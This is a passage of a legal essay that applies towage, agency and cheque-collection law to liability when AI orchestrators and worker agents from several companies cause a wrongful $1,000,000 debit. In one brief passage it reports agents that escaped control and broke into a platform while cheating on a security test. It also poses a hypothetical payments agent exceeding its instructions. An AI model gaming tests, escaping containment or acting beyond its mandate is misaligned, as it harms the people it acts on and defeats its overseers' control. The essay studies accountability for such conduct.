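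In her second opinion in *Ingram Barge Company vs. Raymond & Kimberly Daniels* (November 2016), St. Eve found that neither towing company had been negligent. River crews customarily rely on the gate setting a lockmaster gives them, and the emergency left little time for paperwork. White took the first message for a progress report. He believed the lockmaster could lower the gates within minutes and would do so before the tow reached the cross-current. The judge thought this reasonable because the Corps had put Griffin on the boats to handle communication with the dam, and only the Corps could set or measure the gates.

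She held that Rodriguez was the sole cause of the accident. He had abandoned the plan without telling the boats. An engineer who built a physical model of the dam calculated that the sideways force on the tow was eleven times greater with the gates at 88 feet than it would have been at 16.

The judge believed Ice's testimony and found in his favour, but by then nobody was pressing the case against the helper. If Ingram had lost, it could have deducted Inland Marine's share of the fault from what it owed the residents, so the residents no longer wanted Inland Marine to have a share. Their own lawyer told the judge that there was no evidence against Inland Marine, and Ingram's lawyer generally agreed.

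The Seventh Circuit upheld the judgment in 2017. Wood called the message about opening the gates "certainly troublesome" but accepted the trial judge's decision to believe Ice, who said he had accidentally repeated Griffin's words. Rodriguez should have told the others he was changing the setting, and White was entitled to expect that he would. The residents got nothing from Ingram and could not sue the Corps for Rodriguez's actions, "however negligent or inexplicable."

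Obedience seems to protect a helper only if the order comes from someone entitled to give it. The captain of the *Winnie* reversed his engine on the orders of the man whom both captains had agreed to put in command, and the court excused him. Rodriguez testified that his job was "just to open and close the gates" and that he did what people asked, but St. Eve criticised him for "blind obedience". Federal regulations gave the lockmaster sole authority over the gates, so neither Griffin nor anybody on the boats could order him to move them.

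The trial judge, St. Eve, also considered what would have happened if Ingram had been at fault. An American statute caps a shipowner's liability at the value of the vessel plus its pending freight, the money due for carrying its cargo. A company loses this protection if its managers personally took part in the negligence. St. Eve held that Ingram would have kept it, because White made the decisions that the residents criticised, and Ingram's managers left navigation to its captains. The Seventh Circuit did not comment on that part of her opinion.

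### A cap set by one tug

When several vessels take part in an accident, a court must decide which of them count towards the liability cap. The leading Canadian case arose from an accident in Montreal on 7 November 1980. The Federal Court of Appeal's *Rhone (The) v. Peter AB Widener (The)* (1990) sets out the facts.

Four tugs were bringing in the *Peter A.B. Widener*, a barge loaded with grain. It was a former lake ship, 605 feet long, with no engines and a fixed rudder. Great Lakes Towing owned two of the tugs, the *Ohio* and the *South Carolina*. The barge's owner, North Central, had the third, and the fourth came from another towing company. Captain Kelch of the *Ohio* commanded the whole flotilla, although no one above him at Great Lakes had appointed him.

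Kelch took the flotilla across a strong current when he could have gone further downstream, turned there and headed straight into it. He was also using full power, which left him none in reserve. The current caught the barge's bow, part of the *Ohio*'s towing gear broke, and the barge swung into the *Rhône*, a moored wine tanker. The damage was $88,357.89 to the tanker and $49,200 to the barge.

The trial judge blamed the *Ohio*, the *South Carolina* and the barge. He included the *South Carolina* because its captain had not testified, which he thought left a presumption of fault standing. The appeal judges cleared that tug. Statements from the two captains aboard showed that it had carried out the *Ohio*'s orders until the collision, and they held that a helper in that position does not have to produce evidence of its innocence.

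The barge was also under Kelch's command, but its owner was still liable for 20 per cent of the tanker's damage. The barge's captain had failed to realise that the *Ohio* had lost control of the tow, and he had not dropped his anchor, though he could have done so without an order. When the barge did drop an anchor, just after the collision, it stopped drifting.

Great Lakes was liable for the other 80 per cent. Clearing the *South Carolina* did not reduce that share, since the same company owned the *Ohio*, but it mattered once Great Lakes asked to cap its liability. The Canadian cap depended on a vessel's tonnage and applied only if the loss occurred without the owner's "actual fault or privity".

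The lower courts had refused the cap because they considered Kelch a "directing mind" of Great Lakes, which made his mistakes the company's own. This is a different concept from "dominant mind". Kelch was clearly in command of the towing operation, but to be a directing mind he also needed the power to make company policy. In *Ship Rhone v. Ship Peter A.B. Widener et al* (1993), the Supreme Court of Canada held that he lacked that power, so Great Lakes could limit its liability.

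All seven judges agreed that the cap applied even though Kelch had also been directing other companies' vessels, but they disagreed about its size. The claimants wanted it based on the combined tonnage of Great Lakes' two tugs because one of the company's employees had been navigating them together. Five judges counted only the *Ohio*. They thought including the *South Carolina* would stretch the idea of causation too far, because that tug had not been at fault and had not hit the tanker. According to the summary in the CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, the majority accepted that "limitation of liability is not a matter of justice" and that its purpose was to encourage shipping by protecting shipowners.

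Some invented figures show how the two approaches would change what Great Lakes paid. It owed 80 per cent of the tanker's damage and, for breaking its towing contract, all of the barge's, a total of about $120,000. Suppose that the *Ohio*'s tonnage produced a cap of $60,000 and that the *South Carolina*'s would have added $30,000. Great Lakes would pay $60,000 under the majority's approach and $90,000 under the approach of the two dissenters, Justices McLachlin and L'Heureux-Dubé.

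The dissenters thought the wording of the statute, the earlier cases, the purpose of the cap and the practical consequences all favoured counting both tugs. The majority's rule is somewhat arbitrary, because a company that does a job with one large tug faces a higher cap than a company that uses two small ones, if only the lead tug was at fault. But the dissenters' rule is awkward too, because a company that sent an extra tug purely for safety would increase its liability.

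### Operating another company's barge

In January 2013, a tug owned by Nature's Way Marine was moving two oil barges down the Mississippi. The barges belonged to Third Coast Towing and could not propel or steer themselves. They hit a bridge, and one spilled more than 7,000 gallons of oil. Nature's Way spent over $2.99 million on the clean-up, and government bodies spent over $792,000.

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes each "responsible party" strictly liable for a spill's clean-up costs and damages. When the spill comes from a vessel, a responsible party is anyone who owns or operates the vessel, or who has chartered it on terms that hand over full control. The Act caps each party's liability based on the tonnage of the vessels it was operating.

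Nature's Way argued that it operated only its tug, so it asked the federal body that handles such claims to reimburse it over $2.13 million. It presumably put its liability cap at around $860,000. The officials refused because they considered the company an operator of the barge as well.

The Fifth Circuit agreed with them in Judge Elrod's opinion in *United States of America v. Nature's Way Marine, L.L.C* (2018). The Act's definition of "operator" is circular, so the court used the word's ordinary meaning of someone who directs, manages or conducts the affairs of a vessel. Nature's Way had exclusive control of the barge's navigation.

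The company replied that it was only moving the barge as Third Coast directed and had no control over the barge's environmental affairs or inspections. It compared its work to the "mere mechanical activation of pumps", which the U.S. Supreme Court had said was not enough to make someone an operator under a similar statute. Elrod answered that taking a barge down a river requires discretion and judgment, and that Nature's Way "literally was the party that crashed the barge into the bridge". The decision settled only the refund, because the government's claim for its own $792,000 was not before the appeals court.

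Kelch and the crew of the Nature's Way tug had each taken charge of another company's powerless barge and steered it into an obstacle. Their employers got different liability caps because the two statutes tie the cap to different things. The Canadian statute protected a ship's owner from the full cost of what people aboard that ship did. Kelch was aboard the *Ohio*, so the *Ohio*'s tonnage set the limit no matter how many other vessels he directed. Under the Oil Pollution Act, liability starts with the vessel that spilled the oil and extends to whoever was operating it. Nature's Way was liable for the spill because it controlled the barge, and that control also brought the barge's tonnage into the cap.

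The statutes also have different purposes. The Canadian judges treated their cap as a protection for shipowners and were reluctant to count more vessels toward it. Congress wrote the Oil Pollution Act to make companies pay for spills. If a tug's small tonnage set the limit whenever a tug crashed somebody else's oil barge, the tug's owner would often avoid most of the cost of a large spill.

Under Elrod's reasoning, a helper would probably not be an operator, because it does not have exclusive control of the barge. The *Winnie* controlled little more than its own engine. But a helper may still be liable under other statutes. After the accident at Marseilles, the federal government also claimed under the Rivers and Harbors Act, which makes any vessel "used or employed" in damaging a federal dam liable without proof of negligence. Inland Marine objected that the *Loyd Murphy* had neither struck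 the dam nor caused any barge to strike it. St. Eve declined to dismiss the claim, because the boat had played some role in the trip and earlier courts had allowed such claims even against passive barges.

The government and Inland Marine agreed to end that claim before trial. It would probably have failed, since the Act does not apply to damage caused solely by the government's own negligence, and the judge later blamed the lockmaster alone. If the flood had been the cause, the *Loyd Murphy* might have been liable for damage to a federal dam even though its captain had done nothing wrong.

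## Is an orchestrator a dominant mind?

No court or scholar appears to have applied towage law to AI agents, so the reasoning below is original and has no authority behind it. The closest published comparison seems to concern insurance. Afroze's *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* draws on the mutual clubs that shipowners founded in 1855 to propose a similar way to cover harm by AI agents.

The word "mind" need not rule out an orchestrator, because in towage law it only ever meant command. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue more broadly that courts routinely infer or impute intent without direct evidence of anyone's mental state, and can therefore attribute an AI system's conduct to the people responsible for it.

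A more serious difficulty is that an orchestrator has no human crew. In its article on the Marseilles accident, the trade magazine WorkBoat says the test for a job involving several tugs is "whose people are actually in control of the operation". While a pipeline is running, there may be no people in control. A tug's owner pays because the owner employed the master and the master was careless. A firm that loses money because of a pipeline has to look for earlier carelessness, perhaps by an engineer who designed the orchestrator or a manager who decided not to require approvals.

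### The three accidents under the towage rule

In Case A, the orchestrator puts the wrong firm on the list and the payments agent debits it as told. A federal appeals court cleared a tug in much the same position in *Moran Towing & Transp. Co. v. Empresa Hondurena de Vapores*. The tug, the *Ladd*, had only supplied power in obedience to orders from the people in charge of another vessel, and had carried out those orders without negligence. By the same reasoning, a court would presume that the company behind the orchestrator is liable, and S would escape. (Take that company to be O for now. The wholesaler is also a candidate.)

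Under the presumption, the firm would not have to prove which company was in command. It would still have to prove carelessness, but that looks feasible. A careful designer would probably have caught a flaw that lets an orchestrator list an account for a $1,000,000 debit because two names are similar, without comparing an address or a tax number.

In Case B, the list is correct and the payments agent goes beyond it. O can rebut the presumption by showing that the mistake lay in how S's product carried out the work, as the *Dubai Fortune*'s owner did when a tug master misjudged his turn. S then pays if the firm can show that S was careless in designing or testing the agent.

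The Vancouver judge's difficulty in describing the act recurs here. Both "It debited an account that was not on the list" and "It used a permission that covered the account" are true, but the first suggests that S is responsible and the second that whoever granted the permission is. *Acting with AI* (2026) treats control as only one of several factors that matter when an AI agent does harm, along with authorization, reliance, foreseeability and deviation. Deviation is useful in Case B, because the payments agent plainly departed from its instructions, even if someone else made that possible. So S should probably be liable whether or not the others are, and the company that set the permission may have to share the loss.

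Nobody was careless in Case C, so the firm would bear the whole $1,000,000 loss under the towage rule. In *Sturgis*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that when ships collide in a storm or in darkness without fault on either side, each bears its own loss, "although one is much more damaged than the other". A presumption about who was in command does not help the firm, because the commander has to pay only if the command was careless.

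The firm's best argument would be that somebody *was* careless. The *Hector* had a duty to keep a lookout, and perhaps an orchestrator has a duty to check that two companies mean the same thing by "customer number". But judges based the lookout duty on long practice on the water, and A2A is so new that it has hardly any established practice. Expert witnesses would have to explain what a careful supplier does, and they could easily disagree.

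### Four conditions that held at sea

The presumption works best for a tow in which one crew has exclusive command, everyone knows before setting off which crew that is, the other crews have little to decide, and each vessel has one owner. Some pipelines of AI agents have similar features.

Command is exclusive if only the orchestrator can send tasks to the payments agent, but not if two agents instruct each other. Suppose the payments agent sends doubtful accounts to another company's reconciliation agent, which replies with a different account to try, and they continue without going back to the orchestrator. The Eastern District of Pennsylvania dealt with divided command in *Lambie v. The Rescue and The John C. Bradley* (1896). Two tugs, one lashed to each quarter of a ship without power, ran it onto a wreck at the edge of the Schuylkill River. Both masters knew about the wreck, and the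 court rejected their excuse that a sudden puff of wind had caused the accident. Because the masters had "joint and concurrent command", the court treated the tugs as one party and held them jointly liable.

That would help the firm, which could then collect the full loss from either supplier. But the tugs were working together under a single contract. Two suppliers whose agents met during the run have not agreed to work together, so a court might instead follow *Cenac*, in which neither tug took command and each owner was liable for its own crew's carelessness.

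Command can also shift back to the orchestrator's workers through what they report. Suppose a lookup agent returns a customer's bank details and adds that the customer trades under another name and has a second account. The orchestrator's model then revises the plan and adds the second account to the list. A tug master generally knows whether he is hearing a report or an order, but an orchestrator receives both as text, and its model may act on either.

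Artzt and deVadoss's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* describes errors that travel the other way, when agents further down the chain take an earlier fault as fact and turn it into an irreversible action. Whichever way an error travels, the remedy is similar, and somebody has to check what one agent passes to another. At Marseilles, Captain White remained in command partly because he could reject the other captain's suggestions, and once did. If a pipeline's logs showed that the orchestrator adopted everything its workers proposed, a judge would have reason to doubt that it was in command.

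The next condition is that the parties know beforehand who is in command. A customer can satisfy it by listing the permitted worker agents in advance and using contracts that state which company decides what. The captains of the *Canulette* and the *Winnie* satisfied it by agreeing on whistle signals.

Company S joined the wholesaler's pipeline in the middle of a run. S's agent accepted a task, so S arguably agreed to follow instructions for it, just as a tug company does when it answers a call for help. But S may not know whether the orchestrator is taking orders from another agent, and the wholesaler does not know that S is involved. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that AI agents can also create more agents without any record of the legal authority under which each one acts, and that the responsible person may not know the new agents exist.

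This matters mostly for prevention. A captain who knows he is in command can post a lookout, whereas the wholesaler could hardly test how its orchestrator works with a company it had never heard of. But it could have limited the orchestrator to worker agents it had tested. Gabison and Xian suggest that a company's original choice of an AI agent could count as negligent selection, but that the agent's later choice of other agents is more likely to raise a question of negligent supervision. On that view, the wholesaler cannot defend itself merely by saying it never chose S.

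A helper tug usually didn't have much to decide either. The equivalent is a payments agent that accepts only an account number and an amount. A worker agent at the other extreme knows far more than the orchestrator. The orchestrator might ask a debt-collection agent which of 400 overdue accounts the wholesaler may lawfully debit, and use the answer because it can't check it. The sensible rule comes from the *Dubai Fortune* case. The specialist's supplier is liable for mistakes within the specialty, and the company behind the orchestrator is liable for asking the wrong question or ignoring a warning.

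Even simple worker agents tend to exercise more judgment than the *Winnie*'s captain. Two blasts of a whistle had one agreed meaning, but a brief in ordinary language can have several. Gabison and Xian also cite research showing that agents built on language models may behave differently when an instruction is repeated or reworded. A worker agent that takes written instructions will therefore rarely be as passive as a helper tug, and its supplier should not count on the helper's immunity.

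The last condition is that each vessel has a single owner. A company that trains its own model, writes its own orchestrator and runs it on its own machines meets this condition. Many pipelines fall far short of it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) imagines a swarm in which "Claude spawns 17 instances, consults GPT-7, delegates to Qwens" and deals with open-source systems that nobody can identify. Simpler pipelines can also fail, because the orchestrator alone usually involves several companies.

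### Whose mind is it?

The wholesaler wrote the goal and O wrote the orchestrator. Suppose that another company, M, trained the model inside it. In *Sturgis*, Clifford looked for the owner who had appointed the tug's master and could dismiss him. Here each company has some of that power. The wholesaler can stop using the orchestrator, O can rewrite it, and M can retrain or withdraw the model.

Setting the goal is a weak reason to call the wholesaler the dominant mind. In towage, choosing the destination does not normally bring liability for mistakes made on the way, and "correct this quarter's billing errors" was a sound goal. If the wholesaler had instead told the orchestrator to collect from every business with a certain name, the goal itself would have been the mistake, and the wholesaler would be like the dredge's managers who chose to anchor near a pipeline.

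M's claim to be the mind looks stronger at first, since its model produces every plan. But M is rather like a school that trained a tug's master. The school shaped his judgment, but it did not take on the job or know the river. M knew nothing of the wholesaler's customers and did not decide that similar names were enough for a debit. (M may still be liable for a defective model, which is a separate matter from command.)

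That leaves O and the wholesaler, and much depends on what O sold. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, reviews an article by Deborah DeMott, who was the sole reporter for the American Law Institute's current restatement of agency law. In DeMott's view, agentic AI is a tool that one party makes and another uses, and it is the legal agent of neither. Benedict's comparison of a hired tug to a hired anchor failed in *Sturgis* because the tug had a crew. Software has no crew, so if DeMott is right, the comparison may work here.

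If the wholesaler installed the orchestrator on its own machines, set its permissions and ran it, the orchestrator was like an anchor and the wholesaler was in command. If O ran the orchestrator as a service, watched over it and could intervene, O was more like a tug company. Many products fall between the two. For those, a court could ask which company was entitled to make each decision, as in Vancouver. If O built in the name-matching rule and customers could not change it, that decision belonged to O. Whether a person had to approve a large debit was probably the wholesaler's decision. In Case A, both decisions contributed to the loss.

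Artzt and deVadoss would put more weight on the approval. They argue that an organisation should take on legal duties when it chooses to let an AI agent act without prior human review, which suggests that the wholesaler should be liable. The advantage is that the wholesaler always exists and usually knows it started the run. The drawback is that O would have less reason to fix the matching rule, although it is better placed to do so, unless the wholesaler could recover its losses from O.

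Looking for the nearest human being is the wrong way to settle the question. *Operational Agency* (2026) warns that blame can fall on the person closest to the harm, whatever that person controlled. It cites the 2018 death involving an Uber self-driving test vehicle, after which prosecutors charged the safety driver but found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The *Wisconsin*'s stevedore had his hands on the wheel, but the Court rightly didn't treat him as the person in control. A clerk who clicks "approve" on the four-hundredth debit of the afternoon may have no more control than the stevedore did.

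### When a worker agent is no longer a mere helper

Doing a lot of work does not make a worker agent the dominant mind. The *Loyd Murphy*'s crew organised much of the trip at Marseilles, and Judge St. Eve still found that the other captain had command. The extra work gave the crew more things to be careful about. By analogy, a payments agent that also looks up accounts and arranges refunds can go wrong in more ways, and S could be liable for each of them, but O can remain in command.

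The worker agent takes over when it makes the decision that causes the harm and the orchestrator has no real influence over that decision. The assisting captain in *Shaver* did this when he vetoed the other captain's course and chose his own. A payments agent might do it by discarding the list and building another from its own records, or by hiring other agents and directing them to targets it picked.

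Short of that, even a very passive helper has duties. In *Continental*, the Fifth Circuit cited *Chitty v. M/V Valley Voyager*, in which a refuelling tug had tied up to a barge and mostly shut down its engines. Its crew was negligent for not warning the lead tug that it was going too fast. The court added that vessels in this position may also have to use their rudders to avoid a disaster or move somewhere safer. *Chitty* concerned a loss within the flotilla, because the lead tug was liable to the refuelling tug. A stranger's claim might turn out differently, but it is hard to see why a crew should have to warn of danger to its own vessel and not to a bystander's.

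A worker agent can warn only about what it receives. If the payments agent in Case A received the customer's name from the invoice along with the outside firm's account, it had enough to notice that the names did not match, and S should probably have designed it to pause. If it received only an account number and an amount, there was nothing to notice. (S might then have to explain why its agent debits strangers on so little information.)

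A duty to warn demands less than a duty to refuse. The difference matters for a tug, because one that stops pulling in a strong current may cause the very accident its captain fears. A payments agent can usually wait. Under A2A it can ask a question, and no money moves until somebody answers. Causation is also easier to prove. The *Winnie*'s owner escaped liability because nothing its captain did had made a difference, but a payments agent is the last step before the debit, and a pause would normally have prevented the debit.

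So S probably does have to build an agent that refuses a plainly harmful order, such as one to debit every business in a public directory. The agent itself cannot owe a duty, but a company that sells a payments agent that would carry out such an order would struggle to show that it took reasonable care. O'Keefe et al. (2025) go further and argue for "Law-Following AIs", designed to obey the law. They think much of the earlier scholarship relied on outdated assumptions about how badly AI systems reason about laws written in ordinary language. If they are right, S will find it harder to argue that its product could not have recognised an unlawful order.

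The duty should apply only in clear cases. An agent that queried every unusual debit would be of little use to honest customers, and the supplier of a worker agent often cannot see the contract or history that would explain an odd request.

### Srinivasan's presumption

Srinivasan argues that lawmakers have assumed that a human authorised a particular AI system and that a victim can identify its developer, and that both assumptions fail when an orchestrator picks worker agents from several companies. She wants legislators to say how liability should be divided among developers whose agents combined without direct human authorisation. She offers three options without choosing between them: joint and several liability, division according to fault, and a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent "bears primary responsibility". The presumption is close to the towage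 rule, though she does not make the comparison herself.

Srinivasan's presumption falls on the orchestrator's developer, whereas an American court in a towage case presumes against the tug that was operating at the time, and only then looks for its owner. The developer may have written the orchestrator a year earlier and be unable to observe the run. This difference disappears if O sells the orchestrator as a service, because the developer is then also the operator. But if the wholesaler downloaded free code from a volunteer and changed half of it, the presumption seems to fall on the wrong person.

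It also matters exactly what the law would presume, and how O could rebut it. She leaves this open. There are at least three possibilities, and they give different results:

| What the law presumes | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| O was in command, as in towage | O pays if the firm proves carelessness | S pays if it was careless; O pays only for its own fault | The firm bears the loss |
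| O was careless, unless it proves that it took care | O pays unless it can justify matching by name | O pays unless it can justify the permissions it passed on | The firm probably bears the loss |
| O is liable, unless it proves that another company was at fault | O pays, unless S should have paused | S pays | O pays |

The bottom row is the only version that compensates the firm in Case C. It is close to strict liability, since O would pay although it had done nothing wrong. A legislature might accept that because O made it possible for strangers' products to combine and can add the cost to its price. But O might then let its orchestrator work only with O's own worker agents. That would make accidents like Case C rarer, but it would also end much of the open market that A2A is meant to create.

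The version in the middle row would also encourage O to keep records. At present, O has little reason to keep any that might incriminate it. If O had to prove that it had taken care, missing records would hurt O instead of the firm. This fits well with Srinivasan's main demand, a record of every handoff between agents.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a different way to think about control, proposed by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard and based on medieval English law on canines. That law treated most domesticated dogs as safe, regulated dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated foxes and set out to eliminate wolves. The group sorts AI systems similarly, by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. A low-risk system with an accountable owner is a Pomeranian,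 and a high-risk one is a pit bull. Without an accountable owner, a low-risk system is a fox and a high-risk one is a wolf.

In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock says that an agent with access to money is much more dangerous than one without. By that test, S's payments agent is a pit bull in all three accidents, and O's orchestrator probably is too. The scheme implies that somebody should answer for the firm's loss, but it was not designed to choose between several known owners whose agents acted together, as the towage rule is.

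The group's test of control, which it calls domesticity, is also looser than the one in towage. Weinstock uses the word both for an agent's tie to somebody who answers for it and for how far people can control the agent, but these are different things. As an example of wolf-like agents, Farrar gives OpenAI's agents that got onto the internet and broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a security test. OpenAI had lost control of the agents, but they were clearly still OpenAI's, which made them closer to an escaped pit bull. Towage courts avoid this confusion by asking who controlled the harmful act and, separately, who employed that person.

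Weinstock accepts that if his AI agent makes another AI agent, he remains responsible. He expects that responsibility to end only when there are thousands of layers of agents and no way to connect cause and effect. That sounds more like a failure of proof than the absence of an owner, since some company still started the run. But he also describes agents that keep running long after anyone has a use for them, which he compares to stray dogs. Towage law is little help with those agents, because liability under it depends on who was in command.

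*Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), a Legal Theory Blog post, gives the abstract of a forthcoming Harvard paper that proposes remedies. Owned agents would wear a "digital collar", identification showing what the agent can do and who is responsible for it. Agents with no identifiable principal could incorporate, and would need assets or insurance before they could use the open network. The collar would help with worker agents chosen during a run, because the wholesaler could at least find out that S was involved. To settle who was in command, the collar would also have to show who was directing the agent at that moment, and whether the responsible party was the deployer, the supplier or the company that trained the model.

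Animal law could also support a stricter rule. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests a statute modelled on Britain's Animals Act 1971, under which a user who knew that an AI agent was dangerous and lost control of it would pay for the harm without proof of fault. The paper concedes that if AI agents misbehave only rarely and at random, users will seldom know that theirs are dangerous. The statute might cover Case B, in which the payments agent exceeded its instructions, if somebody had known that it was prone to do so. It would not help the firm in Case C, where every agent did what its supplier said it would and nobody lost control of one.

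## Sub-agents: who answers for an agent's agent

While towage cases depend on who was in command when the accident happened, agency law depends more on what each company agreed beforehand to do, and for whom. When one company takes on a job and passes part of it to another, fairly detailed rules determine which of them must compensate the customer if the second one fails, but those rules offer much less to someone who had no agreement with either company.

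### Sub-agents and co-agents

American lawyers usually start with the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). The Institute is a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, so its restatements aren't binding, but courts often cite them.

Under section 3.15, an agent who has agreed to do a job for a principal needs the principal's authority to appoint a sub-agent for any part of it. The sub-agent then works for both and owes them duties, including a duty to obey lawful instructions. If the sub-agent does the job badly, the agent who appointed it is responsible to the principal.

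Suppose a collector asks a London dealer to sell a painting, and the dealer sends it to an auctioneer in Paris, who loses it. If the dealer had agreed to sell the painting, the auctioneer was a sub-agent and the dealer is liable to the collector for the loss. If the dealer had only agreed to find an auctioneer and engage one in the collector's name, the auctioneer was the collector's own agent, which lawyers call a co-agent of the dealer, and the dealer is liable only for carelessness in finding one. The dealer's liability depends on what it promised the collector, even though the auctioneer's work is the same in both cases, and people often don't put that promise in writing.

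In the wholesaler's accident, company O supplied the orchestrator and company S supplied the payments agent. If O ran the orchestrator as a service and agreed to correct the wholesaler's billing errors, S looks like O's sub-agent. If O's terms say it only introduces customers to outside suppliers and hires those suppliers in the customer's name, S looks like a co-agent. One clause in O's standard terms could therefore move the risk of S's mistakes from O to the wholesaler.

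If the wholesaler had instead run the orchestrator on its own machines, a court could treat the software's choice of S as the wholesaler's own and O as the seller of a tool. On that view, S would not be a sub-agent, because there would be no agent between it and the wholesaler.

S might also deny that it was anyone's agent. The Restatement requires both sides to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. S has never heard of the wholesaler, and would probably say it sells a service to anyone who sends it a task. A court could answer that S agreed to act for O's customers, whoever they were. If the court accepted S's argument, the wholesaler would have to rely on its contract with O and on tort law.

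### The English cases

Under English law, an agent generally may not delegate, but there are many exceptions. In *De Bussche v. Alt* (1878), a shipowner asked a firm in China to sell his ship for at least $90,000. With the owner's approval, the firm passed the job to Alt, a merchant in Japan. Alt bought the ship himself for $90,000 and resold it to a Japanese prince for $160,000.

The Court of Appeal made him hand over the profit, although he had dealt with the firm. The judges said that authority to delegate can come from the customs of a trade, the nature of the job or an emergency, as well as from the principal's words. A substitute whom an agent appoints with that authority can owe duties directly to the principal.

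Later judges read this narrowly. In *Calico Printers' Association v. Barclays Bank* (1931), a textile company had sent goods to Beirut and asked Barclays to have them stored and insured if the buyer didn't take them. Barclays passed the task to the Anglo-Palestine Bank, which forgot to insure the goods, and a fire destroyed them. Mr Justice Wright held that the company had no contract with the Anglo-Palestine Bank. The company had expected Barclays to use a local bank, but there had to be clear proof that it had also authorised Barclays to create a contract between the company and that bank. Barclays was in principle answerable for its sub-agent, but an exemption clause protected it, so the company recovered from neither bank.

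A company that deploys a pipeline could easily end up in the same position if O's contract excludes liability for other suppliers' agents.

The House of Lords opened another way to hold a sub-agent liable in *Henderson v. Merrett Syndicates* (1994). Lloyd's of London is an insurance market, and much of its capital then came from wealthy individuals called Names, who accepted unlimited liability for claims. Many Names joined through a members' agent, who placed them in syndicates. Managing agents ran the syndicates and chose which risks to insure. These Names had contracts with their members' agents, who had separate contracts with the managing agents. After asbestos claims and American hurricanes caused enormous losses, the Names sued.

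The Lords held that the managing agents owed the Names a duty of care in tort, even without a contract between them. The managing agents had held themselves out as experts and taken on the management of the Names' affairs, and the Names had relied on them. The members' agents were also liable in contract for the underwriting they had delegated. So these Names could pursue both levels of the chain if they could prove carelessness. The Lords did not have to decide whether the agents had been careless.

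Lord Goff, who gave the main speech, thought the arrangement at Lloyd's was unusual. When a homeowner hires a builder who hires a subcontractor, everyone normally expects the homeowner to claim against the builder, and the builder against the subcontractor. A tort claim by the homeowner against the subcontractor would bypass the contracts they chose.

The wholesaler's chain looks more like the builder's. A managing agent at Lloyd's knew that it was risking the Names' money and had undertaken to do so with skill, whereas S only published an agent card and accepted a task from O. The wholesaler might still succeed if O's brief identified the wholesaler and S accepted its files knowing that the wholesaler depended on S's skill. The outside firm could not use this argument, because S undertook nothing for the firm and the firm did not rely on S.

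### New York and Massachusetts disagree about cheques

American courts discussed chains of agents most thoroughly in disputes over collecting cheques and drafts, which are written orders to pay. A customer with a cheque payable in a distant town would deposit it at a local bank. That bank would send it to a second bank, which might send it to a third. If one of the later banks was careless or went bankrupt, the customer might never receive the money.

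Courts in New York and Massachusetts reached opposite conclusions in 1839. In New York, the Court for the Trial of Impeachments and Correction of Errors, then the state's highest court and made up mostly of senators, decided *Allen v. Merchants Bank*. A New York bank had taken a bill payable in Philadelphia and sent it to a bank there. When the person in Philadelphia refused to accept the bill, the Philadelphia bank's notary neglected a step the holder needed to claim payment from others. Two lower courts had cleared the New York bank, but the highest court held it liable.

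Under this "New York rule", the first bank is liable to its customer for every bank after it. Under the "Massachusetts rule", from *Fabens v. Mercantile Bank*, the first bank is liable only if it was careless in choosing or instructing the next bank. Courts in other states soon disagreed, and a Montana court remarked in *Power v. First Nat. Bank* (1887) that courts had answered the question in at least three ways.

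The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the New York rule for federal courts in 1884, in *Exchange National Bank of Pittsburgh v. Third National Bank of New York*. The Pittsburgh bank had sent the New York bank eleven drafts addressed to the secretary of the Newark Tea Tray Company, and the New York bank sent them on to a bank in Newark. The drafts were payable after four months, and in the meantime the Newark bank was supposed to obtain the company's formal promise to pay. Instead, it let the secretary promise in his own name, and the Pittsburgh bank did not find out until the first draft fell due. By then the people who had written the drafts were insolvent.

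The New York bank argued that it had carefully chosen a competent bank in Newark and instructed it properly, but the Court held it liable. Justice Blatchford distinguished undertaking to get a thing done from merely agreeing to represent somebody. A bank that accepts a draft for collection undertakes to collect it, and the other banks are its means of doing so. In an earlier federal decision, *First National Bank of Chicago v. Reno County Bank*, the court similarly described the first bank as an independent contractor, someone hired for a result, whose helpers are its own agents and not the customer's.

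Practical arguments support this too. The customer did not choose the later banks and may not know their names. The first bank deals with them regularly, can stop using a bad one, and can claim from the next bank under its own contract.

However, the New York rule is hard on the first bank. In *City of Douglas v. Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas*, the court described the first bank as in effect guaranteeing the solvency and diligence of the banks it uses. One member of the court in *Allen* argued that the banks' fees did not justify so much risk, since they charged no commission for collection beyond their expenses and the difference in exchange between the two cities. He accepted that an additional commission might have been a good reason to hold them liable for their correspondents.

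Under his argument, how an orchestrator's supplier charges would matter. A supplier that takes a percentage of every task its orchestrator hands out is paid partly for the work of others, so it has a weaker objection to being held liable for that work. A supplier that charges a flat fee for software is closer to the banks he had in mind.

The argument for the Massachusetts rule that applies best to AI agents is based on authority. A customer who deposits a cheque knows that the home bank can't collect the money in person, and so permits it to use another bank. The second bank becomes the customer's agent, and the customer can sue the bank that was careless.

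Courts that followed the New York rule generally let the customer sue only the first bank, although after *Allen* a New York court suggested in *Bank of Orleans v. Smith* that the customer might be able to choose between suing the first bank and suing the later one. The customer therefore cannot ordinarily sue the careless bank under the New York rule, or the bank it knows under the other rule.

### A cheque for $9,000

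The US Supreme Court case *Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond v. Malloy* (1924) involved a longer chain. On 1 December 1920, Malloy Brothers deposited a $9,000 cheque, drawn on the Bank of Lumber Bridge in North Carolina, with a bank in Perry, Florida. The Perry bank sent it to Jacksonville, and it then went through Atlanta to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The Richmond bank mailed it directly to the Lumber Bridge bank and asked for payment.

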